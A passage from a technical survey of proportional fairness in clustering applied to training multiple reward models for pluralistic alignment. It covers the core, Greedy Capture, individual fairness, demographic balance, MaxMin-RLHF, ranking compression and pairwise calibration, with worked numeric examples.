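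Squared distance and log-loss, two common training measures, are unsuitable as distances because they violate the triangle inequality. Even on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two steps through 1 add up to 2. Treating people's choices as points in Euclidean space doesn't help either. If each choice is coded as 0 or 1, Euclidean distance is the square root of the number of disagreements, so a factor of 2 in distance corresponds to a factor of 4 in disagreements.

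*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works directly with rewards, so it doesn't need a metric. Its algorithm selects $k$ responses to a prompt from a larger pool. It gives each person a budget of 1 and gradually lowers a reward threshold, selecting a response once the people who score it above the threshold can jointly contribute $n/k$ from their budgets. The selected responses satisfy a form of justified representation, which is a different fairness condition from the core. Because the same threshold applies to everyone, a reward of 0.8 has to mean the same for each person, and separately fitted reward functions don't ensure this.

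When distance is measured by disagreement, the 2-core requires a set of rewards such that, for every alternative reward function, fewer than a quota of people disagree with every reward in the set more than twice as often as they disagree with the alternative. The August 2026 theorem guarantees that such a set exists if a reward may copy any one rater's choices.

Suppose five rewards serve 1,000 people, so the Hare quota is 200, and some possible reward disagrees with each member of a group of 300 on 10% of comparisons. If the five chosen rewards are in the 2-core, at least 101 members of the group must have one that disagrees with them on at most 20%. The other 199 may do worse, but by the triangle inequality their disagreement is at most 40%, because the group's members are close to one another.

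Greedy Capture does better for this group than its factor of 2.414 suggests. When the balls reach a radius of 10%, the ball around the shared reward covers all 300 people, so fewer than 200 of them can remain unassigned. At least 101 therefore have a reward within 10%, and the rest have one within 30%.

The guarantee is weak for groups whose members agree less. A reward that chose at random would disagree with anyone about half the time. If a group's best shared reward disagrees with each member on 25% of comparisons, the 2-core allows a set of rewards that serve the whole group no better than chance. Inconsistent raters make this more likely, since someone who departs from their usual choice 25% of the time will disagree with even an ideal reward that often.

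A blocking coalition also needs every member to gain, so one member who would not gain is enough to defeat a complaint. In *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) study a stricter version in which a group can object if the alternative lowers its members' total distance. They prove that no constant factor is always achievable under this version, even on a line, because the required factor grows with the square root of the number of people. If only groups of at least twice the Hare quota may object, however, some clustering always meets a factor of 5.

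### How many centres a group needs

The number of reward functions determines how large a group must be to have any claim to protection. The table gives the smallest protected share and the equivalent number of people in a population of 1,000.

| $k$ | Hare quota: at least | People in 1,000 | Droop quota: more than | People in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 501 |
| 2 | 50% | 500 | 33.3% | 334 |
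| 3 | 33.3% | 334 | 25% | 251 |
| 5 | 20% | 200 | 16.7% | 167 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 | 4.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 2% | 20 | 1.96% | 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 0.99% | 10 |

Choosing the Droop quota helps medium-sized groups when there are few centres, but it makes almost no difference to a 2% group. Protecting such a group takes about 50 reward functions. If 1,000 people make five comparisons each, that leaves an average of 100 comparisons per reward, and the earlier calculations showed how large the errors then become. A developer can lower the quota by adding rewards, but each added reward leaves fewer comparisons for fitting the others.

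Small quotas also need large samples, because the people who rate answers usually represent a larger population. Micha and Shah recount Chen and colleagues' proof that a clustering that is fair to a large enough random sample is also approximately fair to the population, meaning that only groups slightly above the quota can object. The sample size in this proof grows with $k^3$, but only with the logarithm of the number of possible centres. Going from five rewards to 50 multiplies the proof's sample size by at least a thousand. That size is sufficient, but smaller samples may work in practice. Kraiczy and colleagues prove a related result for their own fairness condition, assuming that each person's reward is a product of personal weights and shared features of the responses. Their sample needs to grow only logarithmically with the population.

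### Numbers as a claim to representation

One argument for a quota is that it stops a few remote people from taking a centre from a large group, which can happen under k-center and k-means. Data from careless raters and spammers also look remote, so a rule based on distance may reserve a reward function for noise. A quota prevents this unless the spammers are numerous and give similar answers. With 20 centres, a coordinated 5% of raters would have the same claim to a centre as a real community of that size.

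The developer also doesn't need to know anyone's demographic group. The guarantee covers every set of people who meet the quota and share a better alternative, including overlapping groups and groups nobody thought to name. Micha and Shah contrast this with definitions that protect groups listed in advance, since developers may not know which groups need protection. This matters for preference data because people who share a demographic label often disagree, and the quota applies to people who agree, whatever their labels.

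The main objection is that a quota excludes small groups by design. With five rewards, a 2% minority has no claim to one, however united it is and however badly the existing rewards fit it. The k-means objective at least gives some weight to a group's distance from the existing centres. One defence of the quota is that giving a centre to 2% of people takes it away from a much larger group. This is convincing for the city and its parks, where thousands of people would have to share one. It is weaker when $k$ is a limit the developer chose, or when Greedy Capture leaves centres unused.

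Choosing $k$ means choosing which groups are large enough to have a claim. Reducing the number of rewards from ten to nine removes a 10% group's claim, even though nobody's views have changed. The quota is also based on raters, so a community that makes up 10% of users but only 2% of raters is treated as a 2% group.

Unequal weights can correct for this, and Cookson and colleagues' theorem covers people with different weights. A developer could also use weights to lift a small group above the quota. With five rewards and the Hare quota, each member of a 2% minority would have to count slightly more than 12 times as much as anyone else. To set those weights, the developer would need to know who belongs to the minority, and would lose the advantage of not needing labels.

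## Other definitions of fair clustering and their conflicts

A set of centres can be in the core even if a small group gets far more centres than a large one. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 11 centres to place, where 10,000 people share one position and 1,000 share another. Placing one centre at the first position and ten at the second satisfies the core, because everyone has a centre exactly where they are. The imbalance makes no difference to people who only use the nearest centre, but it matters a great deal if each centre is a member of a citizens' panel with a vote.

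### More centres for larger groups

Aziz and colleagues propose proportionally representative fairness (PRF) for such cases. Take any group $S$ of at least $\ell n/k$ people in which no two members are further apart than $y$. At least $\ell$ of the chosen centres must then lie within $y$ of some member:

$$\big|\{c \in X : d(i,c) \le y \text{ for some } i \in S\}\big| \ge \ell$$

The 10,000 people in the example share one position and make up ten quotas, so ten centres have to be there.

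If the centres must come from a fixed list, a group can claim only as many as the list contains within $y$ of every member. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* connects this version to voting theory. It treats each person as approving every possible centre within distance $y$, and applies a rule for approval elections at every value of $y$. The weaker rule, metric justified representation (mJR), requires that whenever a quota of people are all within $y$ of the same possible centre, at least one of them has a chosen centre within $y$. Metric proportional justified representation (mPJR) also gives larger groups more centres, and for a fixed list it is the same as PRF.

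Greedy Capture always satisfies mJR but can violate mPJR. The Expanding Approvals algorithm satisfies both. It gives each person a budget of $k/n$ and grows balls around the possible centres. When the people inside a ball can jointly pay 1, it opens a centre there and deducts a total of 1 from their budgets. A group of $\ell$ quotas starts with a joint budget of $\ell$. If some unopened centre is within $y$ of all its members when the balls reach radius $y$, the group must have less than 1 left. It has therefore helped pay for at least $\ell$ centres, each within $y$ of a member.

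PRF is always achievable, even where the exact core is empty. In the earlier example of two distant trios and three centres, any two people meet the quota, and the core can require two centres for each trio. Under PRF, one centre in the middle of each trio is enough, because three people make up only one and a half quotas. A clustering that satisfies PRF is also within a factor of 2.414 of the core if centres come from a fixed list, the same factor as for Greedy Capture, and within about 3.56 if centres may go anywhere.

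Suppose ten reward models serve 1,000 people, and any two members of a group of 600 disagree on at most 20% of comparisons. PRF then requires six reward models that each disagree with some member on at most 20%. All six could be close to the same member, and then other members might disagree with them on up to 40%. Near-duplicates are also wasteful if each user gets only the nearest model, since the developer could have used them for people with other views. PRF makes more sense when a group's influence depends on how many models it has, such as when the developer picks a model at random for each reply.

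mPJR also suits a product that shows each user answers from their $q$ nearest rewards. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* proves that under mPJR, no group entitled to $\ell$ rewards can propose $\ell$ or fewer alternatives that would bring every member's $q$-th nearest reward more than five times closer.

PRF does little for groups below the quota. In the earlier example with camps of 45%, 45% and 10%, Greedy Capture left the third centre unused. Expanding Approvals opens it. Each centre uses up a weight of 1. Each large camp starts with 1.35 and has 0.35 left after its own centre opens, and the minority has 0.30, so the remaining weight is exactly enough for one more centre. If centres have to be at people's positions, the third opens when the balls reach a radius of 3.16. It may land on the minority or duplicate a large camp's centre, and PRF allows either.

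A developer who used another algorithm might want to check whether its output satisfies PRF, but checking a fairness property can be harder than constructing an output that satisfies it. In approval elections, verifying proportional justified representation is coNP-complete, according to *Check, Please* (2026), so no efficient general method is known.

### A centre within reach of each person

Individual fairness, which Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019) introduced in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, makes a promise to every person instead of every large group. Let $r(i)$ be the radius of the smallest ball around person $i$ that contains at least $n/k$ people, including $i$. A clustering is $\beta$-individually fair if

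$$D_i(X) \le \beta\, r(i) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

The guaranteed distance to a centre depends on local density. If the centres are hospitals, a city resident can expect one nearby, while a rural resident has to accept a longer journey.

A factor of 1 is always achievable on a line but not in the plane. Jung and colleagues place 12 people at the corners of three distant squares with sides of length 1, and allow four centres. The quota is three people, so everyone's radius is 1. At least one square gets no more than one centre, and the person diagonally opposite that centre is $\sqrt2$ away, or 2 if distance is measured along the sides.

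A factor of 2 is always achievable by taking the method that turns fractional centres into whole ones in the 2-core proof and applying it to balls that each hold a quota of people.

Individual fairness is closely related to the core. If everyone's own position may be a centre, *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* shows that any clustering in the $\alpha$-core is $(1+\alpha)$-individually fair, and that any $\beta$-individually fair clustering is in the $2\beta$-core. To prove the first claim, consider the people in the smallest ball around person $j$ that holds a quota. They can't form a blocking coalition for a centre at $j$'s position, so at least one of them has a centre within $\alpha$ times their distance to $j$. By the triangle inequality, $j$ then has a centre within $(1+\alpha)$ times the ball's radius.

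Individual fairness therefore has the same weakness as the quota, even though it covers everyone. Suppose five rewards serve 1,000 people, and 20 of them agree with one another but disagree with everyone else on 45% of comparisons. The quota is 200 people, so a ball around one of the 20 must include 180 outsiders, which makes its radius 45%. A factor of 2 then allows the group's nearest reward to disagree with it on 90% of comparisons, which is no protection. With 50 rewards, the quota is 20, the radius falls to zero, and the group must get a reward that matches it exactly.

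### When new members move the centre

The definitions above assume that a centre stays where it is when more people join its cluster, as a park or hospital does. When the centre is a reward model, new members usually change it, because developers train it on the whole cluster's pooled comparisons.

Suppose five rewards serve 1,000 people, and 200 of them choose the casual draft of an email 90% of the time. They meet the quota of 200, so Greedy Capture opens a reward at their position. Another 150 people choose the casual draft 30% of the time. They are too few to open their own reward, so they join this one, which is the nearest. After retraining on all 350 members, the reward predicts a casual choice 64% of the time. The first 200 people are now 26 percentage points away from it and would all be better off in a cluster of their own, so the clustering is no longer in the core, even if it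 was before retraining.

Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, study losses that depend on a cluster's members instead of its centre. One of their motivating examples is clustered federated learning, in which separate data holders train a shared model with the others in their cluster and want those others to have similar data. Let $\ell_i(C)$ be person $i$'s loss in cluster $C$, and let $C(i)$ be the cluster they are in now. A clustering is in the $\alpha$-core if there is no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people with

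$$\alpha\,\ell_i(S) < \ell_i(C(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

The average distance to fellow members is a useful loss for reward models. If retraining moves the centre to the members' average position, no one's distance from the centre can exceed their average distance to the members. In the email example, both distances are 26 points for the original 200.

The core is harder to achieve in this setting, so Caragiannis and colleagues also study a weaker condition called fully justified representation (FJR). A group can object under FJR only if its members' largest loss in the new cluster would be smaller than the smallest loss any of them has now:

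$$\max_{i\in S}\ell_i(S) < \min_{j \in S}\ell_j(C(j))$$

*Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2025) adds a mixed loss, a member's distance to the cluster's centre plus its largest distance to another member. The two distances may measure different things. The table gives the known limits, including a lower bound for the largest-distance loss that Cookson and colleagues cite in their June 2026 paper on the core.

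| What a person's loss depends on | Core factor that is always achievable | Core factor below which there are counterexamples | Exact FJR always achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, in any way at all | none | any finite factor fails | yes |
| Average distance to members | grows in proportion to $n/k$ | 1.366 | yes |
| Largest distance to a member | 2 | 1.149 | yes |
| Distance to centre plus largest distance to a member | 3 | 2 | yes |

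A simple greedy procedure always achieves FJR. From the people who remain, it repeatedly picks the group of at least quota size whose largest loss is smallest, and makes that group a cluster. Suppose some group $S$ later objects. When the procedure placed the first member of $S$, all of $S$ was still available, so the cluster it chose had a largest loss no greater than that of $S$, and that member has no grounds for objecting.

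Since this argument works for any loss, a developer could define $\ell_i(C)$ as the share of person $i$'s comparisons that a reward trained on cluster $C$ would get wrong. If 200 people could share a reward that was wrong at most 10% of the time for each of them, FJR would guarantee that at least one of them already has a reward that good. This is hard to compute because finding the best group would mean training a reward for every possible group. If the loss uses distances instead of trained rewards, an efficient algorithm achieves FJR within a factor of 4 for the average distance and 2 for the largest.

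That algorithm is a version of Greedy Capture in which a ball stops growing once it opens, so a cluster doesn't change after it forms. In the example, the 200 would keep the same reward. The 150 would join a looser cluster with other people left out of the compact clusters, and their reward would be an average of that cluster's preferences.

The choice of loss also affects which algorithm looks fair in practice. In experiments by Chen and colleagues that measured distance to the nearest centre, k-means++ did better than Greedy Capture. Caragiannis and colleagues used the same datasets but measured distance to fellow members, and Greedy Capture did much better than k-means++.

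The mixed loss describes a reward model better than either of its parts does, because users care how well the reward fits them, and the other members of their cluster determine how the reward will change. The description is still inexact, because a group that leaves in Cookson, Shah and Yu's model may choose any available centre, whereas a group of raters gets the reward its own data produce.

### Demographic balance and a 90/10 population

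The remaining definitions protect groups that someone has named in advance. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, start from the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a decision rule can be discriminatory even if it never uses a protected attribute such as race. A cluster that contains only one race could stand in for race in a later decision. They therefore ask for a mix in every cluster. With two groups, A and B, the balance of a clustering is

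$$\min_{C}\ \min\left(\frac{A_C}{B_C}, \frac{B_C}{A_C}\right)$$

where $A_C$ and $B_C$ are the numbers of people from each group in cluster $C$. The developer sets a minimum balance and minimises the usual distances subject to it.

No clustering can have a higher balance than the population itself. In a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority, the maximum is 1/9, and a clustering reaches it only if every cluster is exactly 90% majority. This is always possible. Chierichetti and colleagues first divide people into small sets with the right mix, such as nine majority members and one minority member, and then cluster the sets. Some people may end up in one cluster even though another cluster's centre is closer. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) introduces two techniques for applying this method to large datasets.

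For reward models, the result can be the opposite of representation. Suppose the majority chooses the formal draft 90% of the time and the minority 20%. Ordinary clustering with $k=2$ gives each group a reward that fits it. Full balance puts both groups in both clusters, so each reward predicts

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$$

Both rewards are 7 points from the majority and 63 from the minority. Adding more clusters doesn't help, because each has the same mix and its reward still predicts 0.83. Loosening the rule slightly doesn't help much either. If the minority's share may vary between 8% and 12%, the reward closest to the minority predicts 0.816, which is still almost 62 points away.

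Balance causes this damage only when values follow group lines, so a developer who wants to preserve disagreement shouldn't use it in that case. If 30% of each group prefers the casual draft, clustering by preference already produces two clusters in which 90% of people belong to the majority group, and the constraint changes nothing. Balance is useful when values partly follow group lines, if the developer has a reason to stop cluster membership from revealing a protected attribute and accepts a worse fit.

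### Quotas on centres and socially fair clustering

Centre quotas constrain the centres instead of the clusters. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) requires the number of centres from group $h$ to lie between a lower and an upper bound. Other researchers first proposed such quotas for choosing a few items to summarise a dataset. A developer can always satisfy them if each group has enough members and the bounds are consistent with $k$.

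With ten rewards that each copy one rater's choices, a proportional quota in the 90/10 population reserves one for a minority member. The quota doesn't depend on distances, so that person's views may be nothing like the rest of the group's. This is a real concern because Ali and colleagues found low agreement scores within demographic groups. That reward may also serve nobody. Dickerson and colleagues point out that when a developer combines centre quotas with demographic balance, a centre can count towards the quota with nobody assigned to it, so they count only centres that somebody uses.

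Socially fair k-means, which Ghadiri and colleagues proposed in 2021, is concerned with how well the centres fit. In Dickerson and colleagues' formulation, it minimises the average squared distance of the group for which this average is largest:

$$\min_X \max_h \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i \in h} D_i(X)^2$$

Here $n_h$ is the size of group $h$. Dividing by it makes a 2% group count as much as a 50% group. In the earlier example with two camps at distance 1 from the middle and a minority at distance $h$ from the main axis, this rule gives the minority one of the two centres whenever $h$ is above 1.73, whatever the minority's size. Under ordinary k-means, the threshold is higher and rises as the minority shrinks.

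For reward models, this definition would mean choosing the set of rewards that makes the worst-served group's average error as small as possible. A solution always exists because the error doesn't have to fall below a fixed threshold. But an average can hide a badly served subgroup. Groups whose members disagree with each other also have large errors under any small set of rewards, so the method can give them more of the rewards even if another group's neglect would be easier to fix.

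### The worst-off group as the objective

The max-min objective applies a similar idea to a single language model that has to serve everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* takes it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. With $F_u(\pi)$ as group $u$'s average reward from model $\pi$ minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective is

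$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

A solution always exists in principle, but it doesn't guarantee the worst-off group any particular level of reward. The objective needs a separate reward for each group, with groups identified by labels or by clustering, and it can't protect a group that the clustering has already merged into a larger one.

The case for max-min training is strongest when groups care about different things. In one MaxMin-RLHF setup, the majority wants film reviews with positive sentiment and barely cares about length, while the minority wants short reviews and barely cares about sentiment. A short positive review pleases both, but training on a pooled reward puts little pressure on the model to write one. Max-min training does, because a group's small size doesn't reduce its influence. It is also robust to unrepresentative samples. If a community makes up 10% of users but only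 2% of raters, any objective that weights by headcount gives it a fifth of the weight it should have, while max-min gives it full weight as long as its reward is accurate.

When groups want opposite things, however, a tiny group can cause large losses for the others. Suppose the model can write only a formal or a casual email. The majority's reward is 2.20 higher for the formal email, and the minority's is 1.39 higher for the casual one. If nothing else constrains the model, equalising how far each group falls short of its best outcome means writing the formal email 61% of the time. Compared with always writing it, each majority member loses 0.85 and each minority member gains 0.54. With 980 people in the majority and 20 in the minority, the total loss is nearly 80 times the total gain, and the 61% would be the same if the minority were a single person. K-center, which is the max-min rule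 for individuals, has the same defect when it gives two remote people two of three centres.

Measurement error makes this worse. If ten groups are equally well served but one has a hundredth as much data as each of the others, the standard error of its estimated reward might be 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the rest. That group will look like the worst off about 44% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if all the errors were equal, and the model will then train on a reward that is mostly noise.

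Comparing rewards between groups is also a problem, because preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to all of a group's scores fits its choices equally well. In the email example, if each group's two scores average zero, max-min produces the formal draft 50% of the time. Adding 1 to both of the minority's scores raises this to 78%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

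Developers can answer some of these objections by modifying the rule. Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best outcome, as in the 61% calculation, removes the arbitrary constant. It also prevents careless raters from dominating training, because a cluster of people who answer at random has a flat reward and hardly any shortfall. A coordinated group of spammers could still dominate it. Pulling noisy estimates towards the overall average reduces the chance that a group looks worst off by accident, but it also makes a small group with genuinely unusual preferences look more like everyone else. Only more data from that group can avoid this trade-off.

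The remaining objection is that 20 people shouldn't be able to impose such large losses on 980. A developer can set a minimum group size or maximise a weighted mix of the average and the minimum. Either change restores some of the majority's advantage, and no technical method can determine how much of it is fair. Developers can avoid the conflict by giving the groups different models where possible. The objection also relies on the 80-fold figure, which assumes that one person's reward units are worth the same as another's, and comparisons alone can't establish this.

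### Which definitions conflict

The distance-based rules are largely compatible with each other. Any clustering that satisfies mJR is also 2-individually fair and in the 2.414-core, so a developer who runs Greedy Capture gets all three guarantees. Demographic balance and centre quotas ignore distances, and Dickerson and colleagues prove that either one can rule out the distance-based definitions altogether.

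Individual fairness can conflict with balance. Suppose group A has 50 people who always choose the formal draft, group B has 50 who always choose the casual one, and there are two rewards. The quota is 50, so everyone's radius is zero, and individual fairness requires each person to have a reward that agrees with them completely. The clusters must then be A and B. Balance requires each cluster to be half A and half B, which assigns 50 people to a reward that always disagrees with them. Approximating individual fairness doesn't help, because any multiple of a zero radius is still zero. Even if balance let each cluster fall 24 people short of its required number from each group, at least one person would be in the wrong cluster.

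Socially fair clustering also conflicts with balance on this instance, because it can reach zero error and a balanced clustering can't. A balanced clustering can still be in the core here. If the clusters are equal in size, only 25 members of each group are in the wrong one, which is below the quota of 50. The quota shrinks as centres are added, and eventually the misplaced people can form a blocking coalition. Dickerson and colleagues prove that conflicts can occur once the number of centres reaches the value shown in the table.

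| | Individual fairness | Socially fair clustering | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic balance | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Centre quotas | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Centre quotas, which require every colour to have a centre, can erase the views of a third of the population. Suppose 90 people are split equally among three positions, and three rewards serve as the centres. Everyone at the first two positions is blue. At the third, 15 people are red and 15 are green, but all 30 have the same preferences. The quotas put two rewards at the third position, so one of the blue positions gets none. The 30 people there are a large enough group to form a blocking coalition.

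Demographic balance and centre quotas are compatible if balance may be off by up to two people per cluster. The developer can pick centres that satisfy the quotas and divide each group evenly among them, without looking at anyone's views. Dickerson and colleagues also show that adding centre quotas to a balanced clustering at most doubles the k-center distance, given the same tolerance, while adding balance to a clustering with centre quotas can increase it without limit. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) gives the first algorithms for k-median and k-means that satisfy both constraints and come within a constant factor of the best objective value possible under them. The best clustering under both constraints may still fit people very badly.

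Distance-based rules can also conflict when one entitles groups to centres based on their size and the other gives every group equal weight. Take the camps of 45%, 45% and 10% again, with the minority at distance 3 from the main axis and two centres. Under the Droop quota of just over a third, each large camp can claim a centre at its own position. Relaxing the rule by an approximation factor doesn't weaken this claim, because the centre would reduce the distance for the camp's members to zero. The minority is then at a squared distance of 10 from the nearest centre. Socially fair k-means instead gives the minority its own centre and makes the two large camps share the other, at a squared distance of 1 from each. With three centres, both rules allow every group to have its own, but only socially fair k-means requires it, because the minority is still below the quota.

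## Keeping proportions without sorting people into clusters

Clustering places each person in one group, but many people side with one group on some questions and another on others. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues object to clusters partly because preferences shift with context in this way. Several recent methods drop the clusters and try to preserve the proportion of people who hold each opinion.

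### Replacing many rankings with a few

The simplest version of the problem starts with $n$ people's complete rankings of the same answers and replaces them with $k$ rankings. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern and colleagues define three ways for the output to stay proportional. Each applies the Hare quota of $n/k$ people to an opinion instead of a group, for every whole number $t$ from 1 to $k$:

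- Positional proportionality: if at least $t\,n/k$ people have an answer in their top $\ell$, at least $t$ output rankings also have it in their top $\ell$.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least $t\,n/k$ people prefer one answer to another, at least $t$ output rankings put them in that order.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least $t\,n/k$ people have the same set of answers at the top, in any order, at least $t$ output rankings also have that set at the top.

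Suppose four people rank three answers. Two rank them A-B-C, one ranks them B-C-A, and one ranks them C-A-B. With two output rankings, the quota is two people, so an opinion that two or three people share has to appear in at least one output.

| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B and C-B-A | met | fails: three people prefer B to C | fails: two people have A and B as their top two |
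| B-A-C and C-A-B | fails: two people put A first | met | fails: two people put A first |
| A-B-C and B-A-C | fails: two people have C in their top two | fails: two people prefer C to A | met |
| A-B-C and C-A-B | met | met | met |

The paper gives the first three outputs to show that none of the conditions implies another. The last output meets all three.

The people who rank the answers B-C-A and those who rank them C-A-B disagree about which answer is best, and neither group meets the quota alone. They still have a joint claim, because both groups prefer C to A. Under the core, they would have a claim only if a single alternative centre suited both groups better.

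### Why pairwise proportionality can fail

Positional proportionality is always achievable. The proof uses a table with one column for each output ranking and one row for each rank. For each $\ell$, positional proportionality determines how many outputs must have each answer in their top $\ell$ ranks, and the table is filled from the top with that many copies. The copies always fit, because $n$ people have only $\ell n$ places in their top $\ell$ ranks, so the copies required in the top $\ell$ rows take up at most $\ell k$ cells. Some columns may then contain an answer twice. Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching, implies that rearranging the cells within each row can remove these repeats while keeping every answer at the same rank.

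For solid coalitions, the proof treats a ranking as a path through growing sets. For example, the ranking A-B-C passes through {A}, then {A, B}, then {A, B, C}. If each person sends $k/n$ units of flow along their path, every set receives at least its required flow, though possibly in fractions. Because the requirements are whole numbers, some whole-number flow also meets them, by a standard theorem. That flow splits into $k$ paths, which are the output rankings.

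Choosing the rankings one at a time can go wrong. In an example with six people and three output rankings, two rankings that look right at every step make the third impossible, because it would have to put answer 4 first and also have answers 1, 2 and 3 as its top three.

Pairwise proportionality has no such general construction. Halpern and colleagues prove that for every $k \ge 2$ and $n \ge k+2$, there are rankings for which no output satisfies it. In their example with four people and two outputs, there are 24 answers in four blocks of six. Within a block, number the answers 1 to 6:

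1. All four people prefer 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 1, so both outputs must do the same.
2. Exactly two people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 3 to 4, and two prefer 5 to 6. At least one output must include each of these preferences.
3. The six preferences form a loop, so no ranking can include them all.
4. Unanimous preferences between the blocks force every ranking to reject all three divided preferences in at least one block.

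Each of the four people does this in a different block, leaving the other three to share the divided preferences in that block. Two outputs can't divide these preferences in the same way. If one output excludes all three in some block, the other must include all three there, which completes the loop.

When $n$ is at most $k+1$, keeping any $k$ of the original rankings works. If $n=k+1$, a group needs at least $t+1$ people to claim $t$ outputs, so leaving out one person still leaves the group with at least $t$ of its own rankings.

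Failures may be rare in small problems. An exhaustive search found none for four people, two outputs and up to seven answers. A looser version that requires twice as much support for each claim can always be met, but it guarantees little, because an equal split between any ranking and its reverse satisfies it, whatever people think.

Pairwise proportionality is also achievable when preferences are single-crossing, meaning that people can be lined up so that, for any two answers, everyone who prefers the first is at one end. Choosing the ranking of every $n/k$-th person in the line achieves it. If at least $tn/k$ people ($t$ quotas) share a pairwise preference, they fill one end of the line, which includes at least $t$ of the chosen people.

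Preferences are single-peaked if the answers themselves form a line, say from formal to casual, and each person likes answers less the further they lie to either side of a favourite. Then one set of rankings can meet all three conditions. The $d$-th output puts a more formal answer above a more casual one if at least $d$ quotas of people prefer that order, and the reverse if at least $k-d+1$ quotas do. Both thresholds can't be met for the same pair, because that would take $k+1$ quotas, which is more than everyone. People who disagree along several independent dimensions, such as the two camps and the minority in the earlier example, generally fit neither pattern.

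When preferences are single-crossing, the outputs can be copies of real people's rankings, but this is unusual. In another example with four people and two outputs, each pair of people shares a claim that nobody else shares. Copying any two people's rankings therefore violates the claim of the other two under each of the three conditions.

### Matching the split on every comparison

Raters seldom supply complete rankings. Pairwise calibration needs only the share of raters who prefer each answer in a comparison. It uses a set of rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and treats each reward as voting for the answer it scores higher:

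$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big]$$

The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over all comparisons is at most $\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$.

About $1/(4\varepsilon)$ rewards are always enough. Halpern and colleagues prove this by copying the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people and weighting the copies equally. If a share $p$ of the population favours an answer, the share of copies that favour it has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error over random choices of $k$ people is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one choice has an error no larger than that. Five rewards thus guarantee a typical error of at most about 22 percentage points, and 25 guarantee at most 10 points.

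This definition has no quota. If 98% of people agree and the other 2% disagree with them, two rewards with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 match every comparison exactly. But a set that leaves out the smaller group is almost as well calibrated. Omitting a group with share $w$ adds $w^2$ to the squared error on comparisons where the group opposes everyone else. That is 0.01 for a 10% group and 0.0004 for a 2% group. Halving a small group's share roughly halves the k-means penalty for absorbing it, but divides the calibration penalty for omitting it by four. The error of 0.01 guaranteed with 25 rewards would allow a set to ignore a 10% group completely.

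A calibrated set of rewards can also break up a minority's views. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people want formal, short emails and 200 want casual, long ones. Raters compare formal with casual emails and short with long ones, and the set has five equally weighted rewards.

| Type of email favoured | Rewards in set 1 | Rewards in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and short | 4 | 3 |
| Casual and long | 1 | 0 |
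| Casual and short | 0 | 1 |
| Formal and long | 0 | 1 |

Both sets give 20% of the weight to casual emails and 20% to long ones, so both are perfectly calibrated. But every reward in set 2 conflicts with the minority's preference on at least one of the two questions. Anonymous vote shares can't distinguish the two sets, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any calibrated set instead of trying to recover the real groups.

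### Training a calibrated set

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic that adds one reward at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of raters who preferred each answer, instead of the majority's choice.
2. Subtract the current set's prediction $\hat p$ from the observed share to get the remaining error.
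3. Train another reward model on that error, starting from the same language model.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

They trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, using a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average raters per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
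| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models in place of people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On held-out prompts from all four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than any single reward that always selects one answer. The improvement levelled off at around six rewards.

That benchmark is easy to beat where raters are closely divided. On a comparison with a 63/37 split, the best single vote has a squared error of $0.37^2 = 0.137$. An arbitrary reward and its opposite, weighted equally, predict a 50/50 split and have an error of 0.017, although they contain no information about anyone's preferences. The result on Reddit TL;DR is stronger evidence, because at an 84/16 split the single vote's error is 0.026 and the opposite pair's is 0.116.

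The rewards in each set ranked answers differently, but this doesn't show that they represent different values. When Halpern and colleagues asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that the first five rewards ranked highest were all cautious and differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The experiments also didn't measure how well any reward fitted a minority of raters.

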